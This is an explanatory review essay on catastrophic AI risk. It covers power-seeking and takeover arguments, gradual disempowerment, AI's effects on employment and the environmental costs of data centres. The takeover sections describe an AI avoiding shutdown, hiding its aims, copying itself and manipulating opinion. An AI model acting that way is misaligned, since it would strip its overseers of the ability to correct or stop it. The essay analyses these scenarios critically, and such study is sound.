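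Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any one of three states. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown is best in a quarter of the arrangements, and the agent avoids it in the other three quarters. With 99 states in the room, it avoids shutdown in 99 per cent of them.

In an ingenious reply, Thorstad imagines engineers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most arrangements of rewards make Dreamland the agent's best option. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy fix. If they would not, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states does not predict that agents will avoid shutdown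 either. Training also does not assign values at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

Because of these objections, the theorem can't be used to forecast behaviour. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking over the world is also unproven, since Turner and colleagues supported it only with a conjecture. Thorstad mentions another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

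Defenders of the takeover argument can best reply by making a weaker claim. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems do so. Few people want to rule everyone else, yet history has had many dictators. Similarly, if companies run millions of AI agents, a rare failure could be enough. The argument then depends more on its last step, because one rogue system would face resistance from people and perhaps from all the other systems.

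Bales (2025) offers some help with that step in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A society in crisis that had already given AI systems much of its power would be easier to seize, so a less capable system could succeed. The attempt would also be less risky, so even a system with only a modest desire for power might try. Thorstad has shown that the leading arguments do not establish that AI will seek catastrophic power, but he has not shown that it won't. Whether it does may depend on how much power people hand over beforehand.

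### Could people stop it?

Many critics in newspapers and magazines think the real danger is human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Argument from Human Frailty and examine its premises:

- AI can threaten human existence only through human failings such as ignorance, recklessness or greed. Swoboda and colleagues think this is true of some risks but perhaps not all, since separate researchers could each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination. A defender could call their lack of coordination a failing too. But then every technological accident would count as human frailty, and the premise would be trivial.
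- People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings. The difficulty is that they may be unable to reduce them enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.
- People have good reasons to reduce these failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues find this plausible.
- There is then little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or takeover. This is the weakest premise, because people can do both. They may also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

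The argument does support better regulation and more careful use of AI. It fails as a reason to neglect the decisive pathway.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a hostile superintelligence is possible, but it could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

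Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Some of this follows too easily from the definition, since a system that is better than people at everything will be better at getting round them. But even a system that is good at hacking would need people to run chip factories until robots can do that work, so the dependence on people that Richards and colleagues describe is a real constraint. The system could, however, wait until it no longer needed people before acting against them.

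The decision whether to build a superintelligence at all is the more promising checkpoint, but it works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in advance and all agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined. In any case, the argument's conclusion is only that people can prevent catastrophe, and many who warn of one agree.

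The automated economy is the oddest item on the list because no single decision would create it. Firms would reach it gradually as they replaced workers wherever that was profitable.

### How smaller harms could combine

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with an imagined world in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot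 organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh contrasts an AI takeover with damage that accumulates. A takeover starts with one superintelligence, reaches almost every part of society and accelerates unchecked. In the accumulative case, many AI systems, none of them seeking to rule the world, cause local damage that spreads along particular connections, such as those between banks and power companies. Society may recover from some of it, but each setback leaves less capacity to deal with the next. She compares this to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a major problem.

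The scenario vividly describes every disaster happening at once, but it gives little evidence of how likely any of them is. Bales explains the mechanism more fully. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with limitless ambitions. In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will make one another much worse, and the combined result could be an existential catastrophe.

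Bales's argument depends mostly on the claim that certain harms reduce a society's general ability to solve problems, so that every other harm does more damage. Inequality can turn frustrated people against the existing order. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's hospitals. Wealthy people can protect themselves with private clinics and gated communities, so those with the most influence have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is happening.

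In one country, the chain might begin when the profits from AI go mainly to a small group of owners, who use private clinics and stop defending the public health budget, and many public clinics close. Meanwhile, AI-written disinformation persuades much of the public that the health agency lies. Some years later, a dangerous virus arrives. Each patient would infect three others if nobody were immune, but scientists have a vaccine that gives full protection.

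Two problems that are manageable separately can become unmanageable together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 per cent of people would normally get vaccinated. Each patient then infects 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak dies out. If either the closed clinics or the disinformation alone lowers vaccination to 70 per cent, each patient infects 0.9 others, and the outbreak still dies out, though more slowly. If together they lower it to 60 per cent, each patient infects 1.2 others, and the outbreak grows. Starting from 1,000 cases, after ten rounds of infection there would be about 350 new cases per round with either harm alone and about 6,200 with both.

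Each link is open to doubt. Bales acknowledged in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results so far. Interactions can also help, as when a dramatic accident leads a government to regulate AI properly. He deliberately leaves such cases aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, so his model shows that a spiral is possible but not that it is more likely than recovery.

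AI could also make other dangers worse without causing the final disaster itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow Ord's term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI that already existed in 2022 could also be a risk factor. Fear of losing an AI race can discourage countries from cooperating on other dangers, and surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens.

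Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that technology companies can resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The dispute ended in an agreement, so it is evidence that companies have leverage but does not show that governments have lost control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not try to calculate AI's net effect, which could be favourable if the technology helped people detect pandemics or prevent wars.

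### When institutions stop needing people

The accumulative pathway need not end in a crash, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that might look prosperous throughout. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies, for example, make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

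Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without force. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and keep order with machines. Elections might continue, but the government would lose much of its practical reason to heed the results. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

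Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has never faced the full situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Competition can bring this about even if no AI system seeks power, so Thorstad's critique does not apply. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps human commanders fears a rival whose AI commanders act faster. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. Making each system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would face the same pressures. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people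 stay comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI activity raises the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model feedback that reinforces the danger but leave out feedback that would check it. He expects people to organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike over AI and other issues. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

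This is a fair criticism, though slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider protest but fear that AI surveillance would let governments stop it before it grew. Jedlička's own history is only limited reassurance, since he says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Conflict over AI might slow its adoption, or it might leave a divided society less able to handle the next crisis, as Bales's model would predict. The critique shows that gradual disempowerment is not the natural end of present trends, but it does not establish that resistance would succeed.

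### When does a slow disaster count as existential?

Humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation, so critics can object that the disaster Kasirzadeh describes would be terrible but not existential. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so damage in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. She is right about how harm spreads, but that doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the worst of COVID-19.

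The claim that damage would be permanent needs a separate argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who had lost their wages, votes and power to strike would have no means of winning them back. Bales argues that a small elite could use AI to hold on to power indefinitely. Both outcomes would be existential under the broad definition, but not under the extinction-only definition that Swoboda and colleagues prefer. The MISTER scenario fits better as a global catastrophic risk, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns catastrophic rather than existential risks.

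### What each pathway implies for present harms

If the catastrophe came in one decisive event, preventing it would be largely separate from addressing present harms. A fairer facial recognition program might have spared Robert Williams his arrest in Detroit, but it would not help control a superintelligence. Preventing a takeover calls for alignment research and tight oversight of the most advanced systems. Money and attention given to one problem are mostly unavailable for the other, which is why some critics call concern about extinction a distraction.

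On the accumulative pathway, reducing present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. A government that limits AI-enabled fraud, protects its power grid and keeps the public's trust is better prepared for a serious shock. Much of the remedy that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes for gradual loss of control likewise concerns how society adopts AI and whether displaced workers can still meet their needs.

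This overlap is limited because, as Kasirzadeh notes, not every social harm from AI has existential implications. A wrongful arrest is a serious injustice even if it has no effect on civilisation's survival, and a government that cared only about catastrophe might ignore it. The harms that matter most on the gradual pathway are those that weaken a society's ability to respond, such as disinformation and concentrated power. If Bales is right that crisis makes a takeover easier, reducing those harms would also help a little against a superintelligence.

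Evidence can help to tell these accounts apart, although none of them has a decisive test.

| Account | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | As AI systems improve, they more often hide their aims, resist shutdown or gather resources that their tasks do not require | Very capable systems keep accepting correction, even when they believe that nobody is watching |
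| Accumulating collapse | Societies recover more slowly after each AI-related shock, and failures spread further between sectors | Institutions learn from each shock and handle the next one better |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments that rely more on revenue from AI and less on workers pay less attention to voters | People keep their political influence and their incomes even where AI does most of the work |

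The breach of Hugging Face fits part of the takeover argument, but it does not show that the system wanted lasting power. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, since it could be deceptive alignment. Slow harms leave more evidence along the way, but researchers must separate AI's contribution from those of recessions, wars and bad government. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how the harms interact and checking the simulations against historical data. Researchers could also use them to identify warning signs to monitor, such as slower recovery from small disruptions.

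## Is AI's effect on jobs a familiar disruption or something larger?

Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s without putting most bank tellers out of work. The average city branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, because machines handled much of the cash. But each branch cost less to run, so banks opened over 40 per cent more branches in cities, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and accounts. Teller numbers fell sharply only later, as customers began to bank by phone.

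Earlier technologies mostly affected jobs in the same way. A machine took over some tasks, which made the product cheaper. Customers then bought more of it or spent the money they saved on something else, and either choice created work that machines could not yet do.

People who lose the old jobs often do badly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, describes Goldman Sachs research on Americans who have lost jobs to technology since 1979. For years afterwards, their real earnings grew more slowly than those of other people who lost jobs, and they were more likely to become unemployed again. Younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much over ten years as the rest. Even a familiar disruption is therefore a serious present harm. It would become a superrisk if the later steps failed and people across the economy could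 find no new work that paid enough to live on.

### If machines can do the new tasks too

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes an imaginary cash machine that could also run the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and advise its customers, all more cheaply than the bank's staff. Banking would still become cheaper and customers would still want new services, but the bank would give the new work to the machine too.

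In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in such an economy. He treats production as a long list of tasks that either people or computers can do. Replacing a person at a task takes a certain amount of computing power, or compute. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every task with a finite amount of compute, though some tasks may need so much that it makes more sense to leave them to people.

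Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand if the economy is to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, need not. Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Even if people specialised in one essential task, as countries specialise in what they do comparatively well, they could not keep it to themselves. The supply of workers is limited while compute keeps growing, so the task would fall further behind the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable.

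From then on, the cost of compute sets a ceiling on wages, because no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, the equations are simple:

total output = *A* × (*Q* + *N* × *c*)

wage = *A* × *c*

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, replacing each would take 50,000 units of compute a year, and each unit produces $1 of output. Each worker then earns $50,000, the value of what the compute needed to replace them would produce, and wages total $5 million. If the economy has 5 million units of compute, output is $10 million and workers receive half of it. With 45 million units, output is $50 million and their share is 10 per cent. With 495 million units, output is $500 million and their share is 1 per cent. Each worker still earns $50,000, but the economy is 50 times larger than at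 the start and almost all the income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could leave the AGI economy, produce things as they used to and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. In reality, these workers would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with data centres for them. Restrepo answers that wages and land rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land could be worse off.

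Total wages also don't show individual losses. A specialist might earn $150,000 because computers cannot yet do one of her tasks. Once they can, her pay falls to the cost of the compute that would replace her, say $50,000. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. But if compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

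In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, so each unit of compute produces more as technology improves. As a result, wages in the model rise too, although labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

All this depends on competitive markets and on compute that grows without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, often take far more computation than mathematics does. If automating essential physical work takes enough computation, people could keep doing it, and keep a meaningful share of income, for a long time. Restrepo's model already lets tasks differ in how much computation they need, so the paper's point is mainly about timing, and suggests that plumbers would have longer to adapt than accountants.

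People keep working in the model, so it does not predict mass unemployment. Whether the result is a disaster depends on who owns the compute. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Without such a policy, most people would depend on wages that no longer grew with the economy, and would lose the economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues consider essential to keeping governments responsive.

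### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment. It uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

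Across all ages, they find no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the gap was 15 per cent.

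Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mostly as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and one of their checks weakens the case. They estimate an 18 per cent decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. When they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to 9 per cent and could more easily be due to chance. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates. But AI is also good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

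In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates for the fall in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. The two economists, who work for Google, studied more than 238 million US job advertisements. Those in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared.

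They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, workers still age into each older group, but no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter while the others stay the same size.

The argument about timing is strong for 2022 and early 2023, when few companies had put AI to serious use, but weaker for later years. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18 per cent estimate. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford, concludes that other causes plausibly explain the early decline, while a direct effect of AI becomes more plausible from 2024.

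Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use public data to look further back. They measure how much worse young workers did than older ones in exposed industries, and compare this gap with the one in other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers' relative decline was about 16 per cent. It was between 15 and 18 per cent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, so the recent decline does not prove that AI had an effect. But older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment stayed roughly steady and there was no recession.

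Studies with data on which firms use AI also have conflicting results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI adoption in Denmark changed workers' tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that US firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. AI has probably made first jobs harder to get in some occupations, but nobody has measured the effect well.

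### Layoffs and the reasons companies give

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). By comparison, the US Labor Department counted 7.4 million workers laid off for any reason from 2023 through 2025, or about 200,000 a month.

The Goldman count relies on companies' explanations, which may be wrong or self-serving. A firm that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI. Another may cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI led to the layoffs but did not replace the workers. The count also leaves out firms that quietly stop hiring, which is the effect Brynjolfsson and colleagues find. It could therefore exaggerate how many workers AI has replaced and still miss much of the harm.

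The reasons companies give for job cuts also change faster than the technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between.

In June, Goldman's economists also used a model to estimate AI's net effect as a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. However, they estimate that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its normal trend. Most of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

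The national figures for November 2026 provide little evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, but partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than the economy's net loss, and a language model could do few of those jobs. One month is also weak evidence because monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*.

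### Past alarms and the case that AI differs

In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that automation was breaking the link between work and income. Unemployment fell from about 5 per cent then to 3.5 per cent five years later. Many similar warnings have proved wrong. Those who expect AI to follow the pattern argue that this is because people can learn new tasks and keep finding new things to want, and because institutions change slowly enough for many workers to adjust. SIEPR notes that companies bought personal computers in the 1980s but saw measurable economic returns only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained staff and reorganised.

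Horses are the usual counterexample to the claim that workers will adapt to AI because they adapted to earlier machines. Railways increased the demand for horses, which carted goods to and from the stations. Then engines took over nearly all their work, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could not retrain, vote or own the machines that replaced them, so their fate is a poor guide to what people would accept. But it does show that demand for a kind of labor can survive new machines for a long time and still collapse once machines can do almost all of the work.

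People disagree about whether there will always be enough valuable tasks that they can do more cheaply than machines. History is good evidence about technologies that replaced some human abilities, but much weaker evidence about one that would replace nearly all of them. As of December 2026, AI still replaces only some, because it is unreliable at open-ended work and robots remain far behind people at many physical tasks. If those limits last, AI's effect on jobs should resemble that of earlier technologies. If they disappear within a few years, history will be a weaker guide, and workers will have less time to adjust than in earlier waves.

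### Signs that would separate disruption from collapse

| Sign | Familiar disruption | Superrisk to work |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls in some industries, then settles | Keeps falling across many occupations while output grows |
| Re-employment | Takes longer, but most people find comparable work | Fails for most people, even after retraining and in good times |
| New kinds of work | Employers hire people to do it | Employers give it to AI from the start |
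| Pay | Depends on how scarce a skill is | Falls whenever AI becomes cheaper to run |

Any one of these signs could have another cause. Labour's share of income can fall because large firms gain market power, for example, and people who lose their jobs in a recession often can't find new ones. But if labour's share fell across many occupations while the economy grew, and the people who lost jobs could not find comparable work, the combination would be hard to explain unless AI could do new tasks as cheaply as old ones.

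So far, the evidence on re-employment fits the familiar pattern. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman, found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei calls these effects comparable in size to those of earlier technologies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has followed a similar trend in exposed and less exposed occupations.

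More worryingly, among long-serving American workers who lost full-time jobs from 2023 through 2025 and found new ones, only about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the previous survey. These figures cover job losses of every kind, so AI may have had little to do with the decline.

The calm of 2026 may also be misleading. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do this again, a recession would bring many layoffs at once, and the first months would look much the same in either column of the table. The recovery would be more informative, because in a familiar disruption employers start hiring again as sales return.

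## How large could AI's effect on the environment become?

Real computers need electricity, water, metals and land, although computing power can grow without limit in Restrepo's model of wages. The growth of AI therefore also harms the environment. Most of this harm arises in or around data centres, the buildings that house the computers.

AI models use electricity during training, when they process vast amounts of data, often for months, and again whenever somebody gives them a task. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that training took about 35 per cent of the power American AI servers drew in 2024 and will take only about 20 per cent in 2030. Everyday use therefore takes more electricity than training, and its share is growing.

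Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Many data centres remove the heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity. The previous edition of the laboratory's report, from 2024, estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. Both estimates cover all computing in data centres, not just AI. The direct use equals about 0.1 per cent of the water that American public suppliers take from rivers and the ground, but one large site can strain a town's supply in a dry region.

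Some of the harm happens before a data centre opens. Chip factories need a lot of electricity and very pure water, and some of the gases they use warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Building the data centre takes steel and concrete. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by 29 per cent since 2020, mainly because it was building and equipping more data centres. Once a site is running, its diesel backup generators and gas turbines can pollute the local air.

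### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity than the year before, and that use at AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent. Data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

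| Data centres | Latest year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World, all | 485 TWh in 2025 (1.7% of world electricity) | 950 TWh (about 3%) |
| World, AI-focused | About 170 TWh in 2025 (0.6%) | About 510 TWh (1.5%) |
| United States, all | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7% of US electricity) | 649 TWh (11.8%) |

The figures for AI-focused sites are inferred from growth rates. The IEA expects these sites to triple their electricity use by 2030, and Kauf (2026) puts growth at conventional sites at 40 per cent over the same period in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency. Both rates fit the IEA's totals only if AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025. The division is rough because conventional sites also run some AI.

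Smith and colleagues project an American total of 521 to 843 TWh. Much of the uncertainty concerns servers that wait for users' requests. Companies install enough of them for the busiest hours, so Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will run at only about a fifth of capacity on average in 2030. If the servers are busier than that and also draw more power when idle, the American total rises by 133 TWh.

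The world and American projections are also inconsistent. In 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, far less than the laboratory's 649. The two organisations use similar methods but make different assumptions about how many chips companies will install. If the laboratory is right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, the world total in 2030 will be closer to 1,170 TWh than to the IEA's 950.

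The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity generation. In its November outlook, the agency expects natural gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. In China, coal supplies nearly half, whereas in the European Union renewable sources supply about 70 per cent. The damage a data centre does can therefore vary greatly with its location.

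AI is a small part of the global climate problem. Data centres would add about 93 TWh of electricity demand a year to 2030, while renewable output grows by about 1,000 TWh a year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Cars, heating, heavy industry and the rest of the power sector account for far more of that warming than AI does.

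### Small queries and large totals

A simple text query might use 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for just under two minutes. An agent that works through a long task might use 50. These are round numbers, chosen to fit Kauf's chart, where text queries take a few tenths of a watt-hour and agentic tasks take tens of watt-hours. The yearly totals for a billion people would be:

| Use per person | Calculation | Yearly total |
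|---|---|---|
| Ten text queries a day | 1 billion × 10 × 365 × 0.3 Wh | 1.1 TWh |
| One agent task a day | 1 billion × 365 × 50 Wh | 18 TWh |
| Ten agent tasks a day | 1 billion × 10 × 365 × 50 Wh | 183 TWh |

Asking a chatbot a question uses very little electricity. The IEA calculates that even if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But ten agent tasks a day for a billion people would use more electricity than all the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Agents can also start tasks for other agents, so the number of people does not limit the number of tasks.

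Efficiency alone may not keep total energy use down. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth using in more places. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a task comes to need half as much energy, total use still falls by a quarter when people do 50 per cent more of it, but rises by half when they do three times as much.

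So far, growth in AI use seems to have outpaced gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused sites is still rising fast. People use AI more both because it has become more efficient (the rebound effect) and because it has become more capable, and nobody has separated the two causes. But efficiency gains have sometimes nearly offset growth in use. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent.

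### Who bears the local costs?

National averages don't show where data centres cluster. Kauf reports that companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry close by. The company wanted more electricity than the local grid could quickly supply, so it brought in gas turbines. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 in 2025, when xAI had no air permit for any of them. The company said temporary turbines did not need one. The county gave xAI a permit for 15 that July.

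Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. There is good evidence that the company added a source of pollution near people who had little say, but much less evidence of how much this has harmed their health. Other towns may face the same problem, because a research firm found that a third of planned American data centres would generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

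Data centres can raise electricity bills for households much further away. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction, which totalled $14.7 billion. Higher prices have not yet brought enough new supply. PJM's auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs to be reliable, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

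Data centres need not raise electricity bills. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower the price for others, because the grid's fixed costs are spread over more sales. Regulators can also make data centres pay for the power lines they need. The unfairness in PJM's case is therefore partly a result of policy.

### What AI might save

AI also reduces energy use, sometimes by a measurable amount. In 2016 Google reported that DeepMind software had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. That figure comes from one company's own buildings, where sensors collected detailed data and the owner had good reason to act on the software's advice.

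The IEA's estimate for the whole world is much larger and less certain. If known applications spread widely, they could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use. This is nearly four times the electricity that the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. Achieving the saving would depend on companies overcoming shortages of data, digital equipment and skilled staff.

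Economic growth could cancel much of the gain. The IEA also estimates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4 per cent higher. Cheaper services can have the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, people might give up public transport for self-driving cars, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*.

Scientific discoveries made with AI could bring larger environmental gains, but their size is even harder to estimate. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its software had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list the following year and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. AI has become far better at science since then, so a breakthrough in clean energy is plausible. Governments cannot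 count on one, though, and emissions would not fall until the new batteries or power stations were built.

### If computing outruns policy

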